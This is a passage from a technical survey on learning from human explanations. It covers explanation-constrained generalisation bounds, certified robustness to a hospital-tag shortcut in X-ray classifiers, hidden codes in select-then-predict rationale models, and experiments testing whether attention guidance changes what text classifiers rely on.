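Write $\tau^-$ for $\tau-\varepsilon_k$ and $\tau^+$ for $\tau+\varepsilon_k$. Theorem 3.2 then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{err}_D(h) \le \text{err}_D(h^*_{\tau^-}) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau^+}) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

Without explanations, the usual bound has the same form, but its first term is the error of the most accurate model in $\mathcal{H}$ and its second is the complexity of all of $\mathcal{H}$. The constraint removes candidate models, which reduces the second term but increases the first if the most accurate models are among those removed. A stricter $\tau$ strengthens both effects.

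The tolerance $\tau$ must be at least $\varepsilon_k$, which is 0.047 with 1,000 annotated inputs. The theorem compares the trained model with models whose expected explanation loss is at most $\tau-\varepsilon_k$, and none exist if $\tau$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_k$, because explanation losses are never negative. A separate theorem allows a tolerance of zero if some candidate model makes no errors and satisfies the constraint perfectly.

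As the number of labels grows, the complexity terms shrink towards zero with or without the constraint, so the benefit of having fewer candidate models shrinks too. Any accuracy lost because the constraint excludes good models remains. Explanation constraints should therefore help most when labels are scarce, and they can't improve the bound when labels are unlimited.

The main reason to exclude the hospital tag is that doing so is expected to improve performance in Indiana, but every error in Theorem 3.2 is an error on $D$, the distribution of images from the two training hospitals. The tag helps to predict pneumonia on those images, so excluding models that use it may increase $\text{err}_D$. In the theorem, this increase counts against the constraint. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to show that a constraint protects against a shortcut.

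### How many labels a constraint can save

Theorem 4.1 works out the benefit for linear models, $h(x) = w\cdot x$, whose weight vector $w$ has length at most $B$. The inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The constraint is that $w$ must point within an angle $\tau$ of some reference direction $w'$. Without it, the complexity is at most $B/\sqrt{n}$. With it,

$$R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau}) \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{n}}\left(p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\right), \qquad p = \text{erf}\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

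where erf is the error function from statistics, and $p$ is approximately the probability that a random direction lies within $\tau$ of perpendicular to $w'$.

For $d = 100$ and $\tau = 0.2$ radians (about 11.5 degrees), $\sin\tau$ is 0.199 and $p$ is 0.953, so the bracket is $0.189 + 0.023$, or about 0.21. The bound therefore falls from $B/\sqrt{n}$ to about $0.21B/\sqrt{n}$. Since the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the constrained models reach the same bound with about $0.213^2 = 0.045$ times as many labels, or roughly 1/22.

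The reduction is so large because most directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to $w'$. A model usually needs weights that point in one of those directions to fit random coin tosses, but the constraint keeps its weights close to $w'$. In 10 dimensions, the same angle gives a factor of 0.36, and the bound needs about 1/8 of the labels.

The 1/22 applies only to the complexity term. The sampling term in Theorem 3.2 depends on the number of labels as before. The constraint in this example is also very strong, since a person who can give the correct direction to within 11.5 degrees in 100 dimensions has nearly solved the task. A more typical instruction would be to ignore one of the 100 features, such as the tag. Under the same assumptions about the inputs, setting one weight to zero multiplies the complexity bound by $\sqrt{99/100}$, so reaching the same complexity bound takes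 1% fewer labels.

How much the constraint helps also depends on the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that it helps more when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to the reference direction than when they lie mostly along it.

A constraint that excludes the most accurate model can worsen the error bound even though it reduces complexity. As an invented example, let $B = 1$, assume unlimited annotated inputs, and suppose that the most accurate model the constraint allows has an error rate 5 percentage points higher than the most accurate model overall. Leaving aside the sampling terms, the reduction in complexity lowers the error bound by $2(1-0.213)/\sqrt{n}$. This exceeds 5 percentage points only with fewer than about 1,000 labels.

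Theorem 4.2 gives a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units. The usual complexity bound is $2Br/\sqrt{n}$, where $B$ limits the total size of the units' output weights and $r$ limits the typical length of the inputs. Requiring the network's gradient to stay within $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient changes the bound to $3\tau m r/\sqrt{n}$. The new bound is tighter only if $\tau$ is below $2B/(3m)$, which is two thirds of the average weight allowed per unit.

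The proof relies on each unit switching on at a boundary, where the network's gradient jumps. If two networks have nearly the same gradient everywhere, any unit with a large weight must switch on at the same boundary in both. The proof therefore needs the gradients to match at almost every input. Proposition 3.1 can't establish this because it bounds only an average. Pukdee and colleagues leave a version with a weaker condition to future work.

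If the explanation completely determines the label, the savings in labelled examples can be unlimited. *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) studies the classification of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In one of its examples, every graph contains a loop of more than five points and either a triangle or a square, and the label depends on which of those two shapes is present. If every possible classifier is a candidate, no finite number of labels is enough, because the training data might have missed any number of different loops. But if each training graph comes with its triangle or square marked, the learner can look for the same shape in a new graph and copy the label. The largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way, which is a measure of the problem's difficulty,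 then falls from infinity to 2.

This result depends on the *completeness* premise from the argument about human-like behaviour. Zheng and colleagues assume that changes outside the marked part almost never change the correct label. This assumption may fail for human highlights, which often leave out relevant evidence.

### Finding a model that satisfies the constraint

These theorems describe models that already satisfy the constraint on the annotated inputs, but training still has to find one. For neural networks, adding a penalty to the ordinary loss doesn't in general solve the constrained problem. It is also slow: in the experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, computing the training gradients took 2.5 times as long for the explanation loss as for the ordinary loss. They proposed an alternating method instead:

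1. Train a student model on the labelled examples.
2. Find a teacher model whose outputs stay close to the student's on unlabelled inputs, but whose explanation loss is close to $\tau$ or lower.
3. Retrain the student on the labels and the teacher's outputs, then return to step 2.

They compared this method with ordinary training, with a penalty like the one Ross and colleagues used, and with self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled inputs. The first tests used artificial regression tasks with 100 features, 10 to 50 labelled examples, 20 inputs with explanations and 1,000 unlabelled inputs. The target was a randomly generated model of the same type as the one being trained, so its exact gradient could serve as a perfect explanation.

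For linear models, the penalty and the alternating method both had much lower error than ordinary training, as expected, since the gradient gives every weight and leaves only a constant to learn. For networks with one hidden layer of 10 units, the alternating method did best when labels were few, and self-training caught up as the number of labels grew. The alternating method also beat a combination of the penalty and self-training, so its use of unlabelled data doesn't fully explain the advantage.

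Pukdee and colleagues measured the distance between each model's gradients and the target's on new inputs. They didn't count how often each model satisfied the constraints, although the paper describes the alternating method as satisfying them more frequently. The alternating method brought the gradients closer than the other methods did, and they found that the penalty failed to carry the constraint over to new data. With only 20 annotated inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term alone in Proposition 3.1 is 0.33, so the theory would have guaranteed little here.

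Increasing the number of features from 25 to 100 made the networks' results under the different methods more alike, whereas in Theorem 4.1 more dimensions mean a greater saving. The theorem concerns linear models that already satisfy the constraint, but these networks had to learn a gradient with 100 components from 20 examples.

Other tests used imperfect explanations. When the researchers added heavy noise to the gradients, the penalty did poorly and the alternating method did much better. They also tested text classification on two datasets, YouTube and Yelp, using 10 to 50 labels, 150 inputs with explanations and 500 unlabelled inputs. They averaged the results over 40 runs. The explanations came from simple rules written by experts, such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive Yelp review. Although each explanation covered only two features, the alternating method was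 the most accurate in most settings.

So even a crude explanation can help when labels are scarce. But none of these experiments used reasons that people gave for individual labels, or tested whether the models avoided a shortcut after a distribution shift.

### Constraints that a finite sample can't teach

Whether annotated examples are enough depends on how the constraint at one input relates to the constraint at another. Pukdee and colleagues call a set of models *EPAC learnable* for a given explanation loss if a finite number of annotated inputs is enough to find a model whose expected explanation loss is close to the lowest in the set. This must hold for every input distribution and for any chosen tolerance and probability of failure.

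The easiest constraints follow a known formula. For example, if every hospital puts its tag in the top-left corner of the image, the developer can require a zero gradient there and compute the explanation loss on any image without asking a radiologist to mark it.

More often, the developer has a person's marks on some images but not the rule behind them. Pukdee and colleagues analyse a simple version in which an unknown function $h'$ gives the value that the model's output should have at each input, and the loss is $|h(x)-h'(x)|$. If $h'$ comes from a known set $\mathcal{C}$, the complexity of the explanation losses is at most

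$$2R_k(\mathcal{H}) + 2R_k(\mathcal{C})$$

The annotated examples must therefore compensate for uncertainty about both the person's rule and the model. This may be manageable for lung boxes, because the lungs are visible in the image and their position follows a pattern a model can learn.

If the constraint at each input is unrelated to the constraints at other inputs, no finite sample can reveal the constraint at an unseen input. This would happen if someone chose the permitted region of each X-ray by tossing a coin. A similar problem arises if radiologists decide what to mark partly from a patient's medical history, because a model that has only the image can't predict what they would have marked.

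### What a small explanation loss guarantees

If a developer has enough annotations to obtain a small bound on the expected loss, that bound applies to the chosen functional, whether or not the functional is faithful. With input gradients, for example, a small bound doesn't rule out the earlier case in which the tag raised the score but the score was flat near the image.

The bound also takes the constraint set as given. A model that follows the radiologist's marks can have a small loss even if the marks leave out evidence that affected the diagnosis.

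The bound applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the annotated ones. The developer could cover images from Indiana by collecting annotations there and computing a new bound, but would learn more by also collecting labels there and measuring the model's accuracy directly.

Finally, the bound limits only the average violation. If a model violates a yes-or-no constraint on at most 4.7% of images, and 3% of images come from portable scanners, it could still violate the constraint on every portable scan. A guarantee for each patient has to cover the worst case. Heo and colleagues move toward such a guarantee by treating learning from explanations as a robustness problem, in which the human explanation determines which changes to the input should not affect the output.

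## Guarantees from restricting or varying the input

An attribution penalty constrains the model's gradient only at the training images. Suppose every NIH tag has brightness 0.2 and every Mount Sinai tag has brightness 0.8. Suppose also that a model adds nothing to its pneumonia score when the brightness is below 0.4 and adds 2 when it is above 0.6, with a smooth rise in between. The score is flat at 0.2 and 0.8, so its gradient with respect to the tag is zero on every training image, and the explanation loss is zero too. But the model still uses the tag to tell the hospitals apart, and swapping one hospital's tag for the other's changes the score by 2.

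This is possible only if the score bends sharply between the two brightness levels. If a score has zero slope at two points a distance $d$ apart, and its curvature never exceeds $c$, its values at those points can differ by at most $cd^2/4$. Here $d$ is 0.6, so a difference of 2 requires a curvature of at least 22. A developer could rule out such a model by limiting its curvature, but a general limit would also restrict how the model responds to the lungs.

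### A penalty that works only on smooth models

Heo and colleagues analyse this problem with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions that training data narrow down. There are two input features, and the second is the shortcut. Before any data arrive, the outputs at inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ have covariance

$$k(x,\tilde{x}) = \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\right)$$

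The *length scale* $\theta_i$ sets how far feature $i$ must move before the output can change much. Each $\theta_i^{-2}$ comes from a gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ means long length scales and smooth functions. To represent a perfectly satisfied penalty, the researchers add the information that the gradient for the second feature is zero at every training input. Theorem 1 then states that moving the second feature by $\delta$ changes the fitted function by

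$$f(x+[0,\delta]^T) - f(x) \ge \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5)$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The way to make the right-hand side small is to make $\alpha/\beta$ small, which smooths the function. The hidden constants must depend on the labels, because if every label is zero the fitted function is zero everywhere and doesn't change at all. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the problem scales than for calculating a number.

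For a neural network with one hidden layer and zero gradients at the training points, Heo and colleagues derive a bound that grows with the squared size of the weights. Developers usually keep weights small with weight decay, which penalises all of them and so weakens the model's response to the lungs as well as the tag. In a two-dimensional demonstration, a network trained with the gradient penalty and little weight decay had a decision boundary that ran in the right direction at each training point but curved between them, and strong weight decay straightened it.

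### Training on varied inputs

To avoid the need for strong smoothing, Heo and colleagues vary the irrelevant features during training:

1. Take an image $x$, its label $y$ and its mask $m$, which is 1 for each irrelevant pixel and 0 elsewhere.
2. Allow each irrelevant pixel to move up or down by at most $\kappa$, and leave the other pixels alone.
3. Find the permitted change that gives the highest loss.
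4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on both the original image and the changed one.

With $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\gamma$ for the weight on the second part, the loss for one image is

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \gamma \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y)$$

Step 3 is usually too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers tried three substitutes:

- *Random variation* adds noise to the irrelevant pixels and averages the loss over several draws.
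- *Worst-case search* takes a few steps, usually seven, in directions that increase the loss. It can miss the worst change.
- *Interval bounds* give an upper limit on the loss over the whole range, and training reduces that limit.

Theorem 2 applies to the Gaussian process again. An input is *covered* if the model's loss there is below a small threshold. *Coverage*, $C$, is the largest distance along the shortcut feature from any possible input to its nearest covered input, so a smaller $C$ is better. The theorem states that

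$$|f(x+[0,\delta]^T)-f(x)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut feature from any input to a training input, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. With $\alpha/\beta = 4$, $\delta_{\max} = 0.5$ and $f_{\max} = 1$, for example, a coverage of 0.1 limits the change to 0.4, and a coverage of 0.01 limits it to 0.04. Better training can thus reduce the effect of the shortcut without making the function smoother. But $C$ is a maximum over every possible input, so nobody can measure it directly for an image classifier, and the theorem doesn't certify any particular model.

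### How interval bounds give a certificate

Interval bounds can certify a particular model on a particular image. Suppose a model computes

$$s = 2\times\text{lungs} + 0.5\times\text{tag} - 1$$

and diagnoses pneumonia when $s$ is positive. For a patient whose lung value is 0.9, let the tag take any value from 0 to 1. The lowest possible score is $1.8+0-1 = 0.8$, and the highest is $1.8+0.5-1 = 1.3$. The whole interval is positive, which proves that no tag in this range can change the diagnosis. If the tag's weight were −1.5, the interval would run from −0.7 to 0.8 and there would be no certificate. Training on the lowest score for a pneumonia patient penalises this second model heavily, with a loss of 1.10 at −0.7 against 0.37 at 0.8.

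The certificate applies only to this patient. For another patient with a lung value of 0.3, the first model's score ranges from −0.4 to 0.1, so the tag determines the diagnosis.

The same arithmetic works in a neural network, one layer at a time. To find the lower end of each interval, the calculation uses the lowest input where the weight is positive and the highest where it is negative. An activation function such as $\max(0,z)$ never decreases, so the calculation can apply it to each end separately. At the last layer, the image has a certificate if the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class.

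These intervals are often too wide. Suppose two hidden units both equal the tag's brightness and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but the interval calculation treats the units as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. So failing to certify a model doesn't prove that it relies on the tag. The excess width can grow with each layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend interval training only for networks with fewer than four layers.

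### When random noise averages out

Random variation has another weakness, which Proposition 1 demonstrates with a linear model. Each of $D$ irrelevant features equals the target $y$ exactly in the training data, while the one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. After training with independent noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features, the weights are

$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{each irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}$$

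For $K = 10$, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.5 when there are 10 irrelevant features but only 0.1 when there are 90. Each of the 90 has a small weight, but together their weights add up to 0.9. The model can recover the shortcut by averaging these features, because independent noise cancels out. A hospital tag covers many pixels, so averaging their brightness would cancel random noise in the same way.

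Noise that moved all the irrelevant features together wouldn't cancel. In this example, their combined weight would be $1/(1+K)$, or 0.09, however many there were. The proposition also doesn't cover worst-case search, which can move all the pixels in one direction. However, Heo and colleagues expect the search to become harder as the number of pixels grows.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers compared the methods on four image datasets. The first places a handwritten digit beside a coloured half-image whose colour reveals the digit in training but points to a different digit at test time. The second has photographs of healthy and diseased leaves in a nutrient solution, and earlier models had used the solution as a shortcut. In the test images, they replaced this background with a uniform average colour. The third has photographs of skin lesions, with a coloured patch in half of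 the non-cancerous images and none of the cancerous ones. The fourth, a six-class subset of Salient ImageNet, has photographs of animals with human-approved masks that mark irrelevant regions.

For the first three, the table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as the digit the model recognises least well. For the fourth, it gives *relative core sensitivity*, which compares the harm from noise in relevant regions with the harm from noise in irrelevant ones and has a best value of 100.

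| Training method | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Random variation | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | not run |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | not run |
| Search and penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Intervals and penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | not run |

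Combining methods helped most on the digits, where half of every image is irrelevant. The gradients suggest that each method made up for a weakness in the other. The penalty alone made the gradient in the coloured half tiny (a median size of 0.0023, against 6.7 for interval training), but it also flattened the model's response to the digit. The ratio of the colour response to the digit response was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with interval training. But the researchers chose their settings on validation images where the colour no longer matched the digit. A developer whose only images come from the two original hospitals would have no such validation set.

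The Salient ImageNet results include a direct measurement of the models' reliance on irrelevant regions. Adding noise to those regions reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 96.4% to 87.5%, but reduced the accuracy of the model trained with search and the penalty only from 94.6% to 93.8%.

Heo and colleagues don't report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the bounds prove that the label can't change. They usually set the range for interval training to the largest value at which training still converged, which may not match the changes a model will encounter in use.

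When the researchers replaced the coloured patch in the skin lesion images with the image's average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% after interval training. These are averages over three runs, and the results varied widely. Still, the interval-trained models' accuracy couldn't have fallen if they had certificates covering this replacement for every image they first classified correctly.

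### Bounding the gradient over a region

A newer method returns to gradients but constrains them over a whole region. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, replace the gradient at the training image with the largest gradient within the permitted range:

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\|$$

This would penalise the model with the step between 0.4 and 0.6, provided the range around a training tag reached the step. If the gradient for the marked features stays below $\delta^*$ throughout the range, moving those features a distance $r$ within the range can change the output by at most $\delta^* r$.

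Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum by random sampling, by search or by interval bounds. Their formulas measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training image. Measuring only this change would miss a model whose score rises steadily with the tag's brightness, because its gradient may be large but is constant. A guarantee about the output needs a bound on the gradient itself.

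The interval version reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.7% on decoy digits and 82.3% on the leaves, against 88.1% and 76.0% for Heo and colleagues' combination of intervals and the penalty. On the skin lesions the two were close, at 71.5% and 70.9%. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the earlier method, so they presumably knew how to run it well. The researchers report that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough, which would greatly reduce the annotation work. The same kind of shortcut recurs across images in these datasets, so 20% may not be enough for shortcuts that vary more.

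They also extended the comparison to film reviews with a planted shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% after ordinary training, 64.7% with the gradient penalty and 83.0% with the search version, though the last two figures varied a lot between runs. They didn't report results for interval bounds on text.

### Models that predict from an excerpt

A developer can remove part of the input instead of training a model to ignore it. If a program cuts the same strip from every X-ray before the classifier receives the image, nothing in the strip, including any tag, can affect the diagnosis, whatever the classifier has learned. This holds for every image because the position of the cut doesn't depend on the image.

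In text, the evidence can be anywhere, so a fixed crop is rarely useful. *Select-then-predict* models learn what to keep. A selector reads the whole text and picks out an excerpt, and a predictor receives only the excerpt. With $\psi(x)$ for the selector's list of ones and zeros and $\phi$ for the predictor, the output is

$$y = \phi(x\odot\psi(x))$$

The design guarantees that changing the unselected words won't affect the output if the excerpt stays the same. But the selector also reads those words, so changing them may change the excerpt and therefore the output.

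The excerpt can also encode the answer. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of a text when the label is negative and the last word when it is positive. The predictor needs only the word's position to output the right label. In a similar code, described in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), a comma stands for one class and a full stop for the other. Training the selector and predictor together for accuracy and short excerpts does not discourage such codes.

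Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a selector to choose a single pixel from each handwritten digit, and the predictor, given only that pixel, classified 96% of the digits correctly. The selector can encode its own classification in the pixel's location, whereas the pixel's brightness alone can't identify a digit so reliably. The paper also proves that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on excerpt length selects at most one feature.

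The excerpt can omit a deciding factor even when the selector doesn't use an arbitrary code. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts mortality in patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin result to choose between the two and then show only the scan or the X-ray, so troponin affects every prediction without appearing in any excerpt.

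*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) tested for hidden codes on a fact-checking task. Each input was a claim followed by a document that either supported or refuted it. A model trained on the documents alone was right 56% of the time, so high accuracy requires the claim. Holvoet then penalised the selector for choosing any words from the claim. The best models selected none of the claim's words and still reached 78% to 80% accuracy on test data. The selector must have compared the claim with the document and passed on the result through its choice of words from the document.

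A separate model trained on full texts was right only 49% of the time on the same excerpts. Part of that drop could come from the unfamiliar, fragmentary text, but the result without the claim doesn't depend on this comparison. Some models trained without the penalty also selected only 2% to 4% of the claim and reached 75% to 77% accuracy, so the problem can arise without deliberate encouragement.

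### Attempts to prevent hidden codes

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second predictor, which tries to recover the label from the words left out. The selector has to make this difficult, so it can't leave out all the real evidence. For a selector that first predicted the label itself, the second predictor's accuracy on short beer reviews fell from 85.8% to 73.6%. But *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) points out that the selector could include all the evidence plus a code, and the main predictor could use only the code.

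The selector can also be trained directly on human rationales. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) argues that this can ease the problem, since the selector must match the words people marked. But the selector can still signal one of two labels by including or omitting a single extra word, which barely affects the match. The human highlights may also reveal the label themselves, as in e-SNLI.

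Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor on randomly chosen parts of the input. These random choices contain no code for the predictor to learn, so the selector has to find features that are informative in themselves. A predictor trained this way can also test a finished selector, but a new one trained on the selector's excerpts can't, because it could learn the code too. Holvoet tried penalising disagreement with a separate model trained on full texts. In her best models, this reduced the accuracy gap between the two predictors from 7 points to 1 when the selector kept 20% of the text, but increased it from 3 points to 12 when the selector kept 10%.

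In another proposal, by Jacovi and Goldberg, the model first predicts from the full text and then builds up an excerpt until the excerpt alone gives the same prediction, according to the summary in *This Reads Like That* (2023). The input is no longer restricted, so the original prediction can depend on anything in the text. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) combines selection with variation by holding the selected features fixed during training and searching for changes to the rest that alter the prediction. Like other worst-case searches, this one can miss such changes.

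A selector with no hidden code can still choose a shortcut. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) notes that earlier selection methods couldn't separate words that predict the label everywhere from words that merely correlate with it in the training data. An X-ray selector with no hidden code might show the hospital tag, though anyone who looked at its selection could then see the problem.

### What a certificate leaves out

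If the developer certifies the X-ray classifier against changes to the tag, the guarantee covers only changes to the pixels in the mask. It doesn't cover a tag in a different corner of an Indiana image, or any features within the lungs that indicate which hospital the image came from.

The range matters just as much, because a proof for small changes in brightness doesn't cover replacing a black tag with a white one. The calculation starts from a particular image, so each new patient needs a new calculation and a new mask, made by a person or a program that finds the tag. The developer can instead certify a held-out sample and use an average-case bound to estimate how many new images from the same source would pass, but not which ones.

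The proof also assumes the mask is correct, so if the mask is wrong, a certificate may show that the model ignores evidence it should use. Even with a perfect mask, the certificate doesn't show how the model uses the remaining pixels. The model that requires two cloudy lungs could ignore the tag completely and still miss pneumonia in one lung.

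## Does matching human highlights change what a model relies on?

To certify a classifier against changes to the hospital tag, someone has to know about the tag, mark it and calculate bounds for each image. Most developers who train on human explanations only add an explanation loss, check that the attributions have moved towards the human marks, and infer that the model now relies on the marked evidence. Researchers have tested that inference by computing attributions with a method not used in training, and by changing the input and recording what happens to the output.

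### Attention on the highlighted words

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, using the SST-2 training set of 6,920 sentences. A heuristic turned people's annotations into highlighted words for each sentence. They trained every version of the model 15 times with different random seeds.

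Their main explanation loss was the average difference between the attention weights in the model's last layer and a target that divided a total weight of one equally among the highlighted words. Attention is therefore the *guided attribution method*, the one used in the explanation loss. A *held-out attribution method* is one that training didn't use.

They measured agreement with the highlights by AUC, which here is the chance that a random highlighted word gets a higher attribution than a random unhighlighted one. AUC is given on a scale from 0 to 100, and random attributions would score about 50. Besides attention, they used several attribution methods that take the whole network into account. Input-times-gradient multiplies the numbers that represent each word by their gradients. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. ALTI and DecompX trace how each word's contribution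 passes from layer to layer.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Constraint on attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Constraint on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
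| Constraint on input-times-gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

The penalty on attention raised agreement with human highlights from 35.6 to 78.6 when measured by attention, but left it at about 51 when measured by input-times-gradient. Among the held-out methods, agreement changed noticeably only for ALTI, by 5.5 points. A developer who looked only at attention would have concluded that the model had learned to use the highlighted words.

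The researchers also compared each model's attributions with those of an ordinary model. On the held-out methods, a guided model's attributions differed from an ordinary model's about as much as those of two ordinary models with different seeds differed from each other.

The penalty raised agreement between attention and the human highlights in the last layer, but barely changed it in most of the layers below. By the last layer, the model has already mixed information from different words. Suppose a person highlighted "wonderful" in a review, and the last layer gives 0.9 of its attention to that word's position. If that position took 0.8 of its contents from the word "film" in the layer below and only 0.2 from "wonderful", then 0.72 of the last layer's information comes from "film" by this route and 0.18 from "wonderful". The explanation loss depends only on the 0.9, so the model can lower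 it by routing the same information as before through the highlighted positions.

### A constraint on the whole network

Attention rollout does this multiplication through all the layers, so it should be harder to satisfy without changing the computation. But an ordinary penalty on rollout barely improved agreement even on rollout itself, which went from 27.9 to 28.7. Training had mostly ignored the explanation loss and reduced the task loss instead. Ferreira and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit:

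$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{explanation}} \le b$$

To choose $b$, they trained models on the explanation loss alone and recorded the lowest value it reached. For rollout, this was 0.032. The loss was 0.064 with the penalty and 0.033 with the constraint.

Constraining rollout raised agreement for every method in the table, including from 58.5 to 76.9 for DecompX. Constraining last-layer attention did not have this effect, so the strictness of training alone doesn't explain the change. The guided method's coverage of the whole network also mattered.

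They then measured F1 scores on the original kind of sentence and on four sets of longer reviews from other sources.

| Training | SST-2 | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Constraint on rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Constraint on input-times-gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

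The models whose attributions agreed best with the highlights across methods did worse on all five sets. Constraining rollout lowered accuracy about as much on the original sentences as elsewhere, which suggests a general loss rather than a special weakness on new sources. Constraining input-times-gradient lowered accuracy more, and the resulting scores on Movies varied greatly between runs.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The highlights may leave out words that help predict the label, as Carton and colleagues found in other datasets. The constraint may also force the network to process information inefficiently, whatever words it uses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

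The effect on attributions also weakened outside the training data. Constraining rollout raised the agreement between input-times-gradient attributions and human highlights by 17 points on SST-2, but by only 7 points on 50 annotated Yelp reviews and about 1 point on Movies. Attributions that match human highlights on familiar sentences, even across several methods, may not match them on other kinds of reviews.

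None of these experiments changed the words in a review to see whether the prediction changed. The evidence about reliance came instead from held-out attribution methods, which can have weaknesses of their own. There is strong evidence that the attention penalty can succeed without much change in the rest of the network. The evidence that the rollout constraint made the model rely on highlighted words is weaker, although agreement among several methods makes this plausible. The study covered only one pretrained model and one task.

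### Random highlights as a control

The attention penalty seemed to help a little on reviews from other sources. The gain on Movies was 2.1 points, but scores varied so much between runs that this could be due to chance. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs scoring badly. If the model didn't rely more on the highlighted words, something else must have produced any real gain.

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested one candidate by guiding attention towards random words. For each text, they picked as many random words as people had highlighted, using unhighlighted words where possible. They trained two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, on sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text is for or against something).

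Guidance towards random words often improved performance about as much as guidance towards human highlights. The researchers suggest that the additional loss adds noise to training, making it harder for a model to memorise its training data. To check this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could reduce its loss only by memorising. Without guidance, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps, and both kinds of guidance hindered this overfitting.

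The changes in attention didn't carry over to SHAP values, a held-out attribution method. This agrees with the results of Ferreira and colleagues. An improvement on new data is therefore poor evidence that a model learned a person's reasons, unless the same training with uninformative reasons doesn't produce it.

Human highlights had an advantage in a second experiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a shortcut in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews. They changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in the selected positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in the selected negative ones. They then tested the models on three versions of the test reviews: one with the same shortcut, one with the punctuation swapped so that it pointed to the wrong label, and one with the original punctuation.

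A model that relies on the punctuation should do very well on the first version and fail on the second. When the shortcut was strong, human highlights reduced this sensitivity to punctuation more than random words did. The random words never included exclamation marks or question marks, so they also directed attention away from the shortcut. The human highlights must therefore have had a further effect, presumably by directing attention towards words that carry the sentiment.

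This experiment measured reliance directly, because the researchers changed the evidence and observed the output. It tested reliance on the punctuation, not on each highlighted word. The shortcut was artificial and the training set was small, but the result shows that guiding attention can sometimes change behaviour, at least when a strong shortcut leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Clothing with planted shortcuts

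To compare several kinds of shortcut, Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset of images in which they controlled all the evidence. They pasted small grey pictures of clothing, in ten classes such as shirts and shoes, onto colour photographs. The task was to name the item of clothing. Because they had placed the clothing themselves, they had an exact mask of it, which they used as the human rationale.

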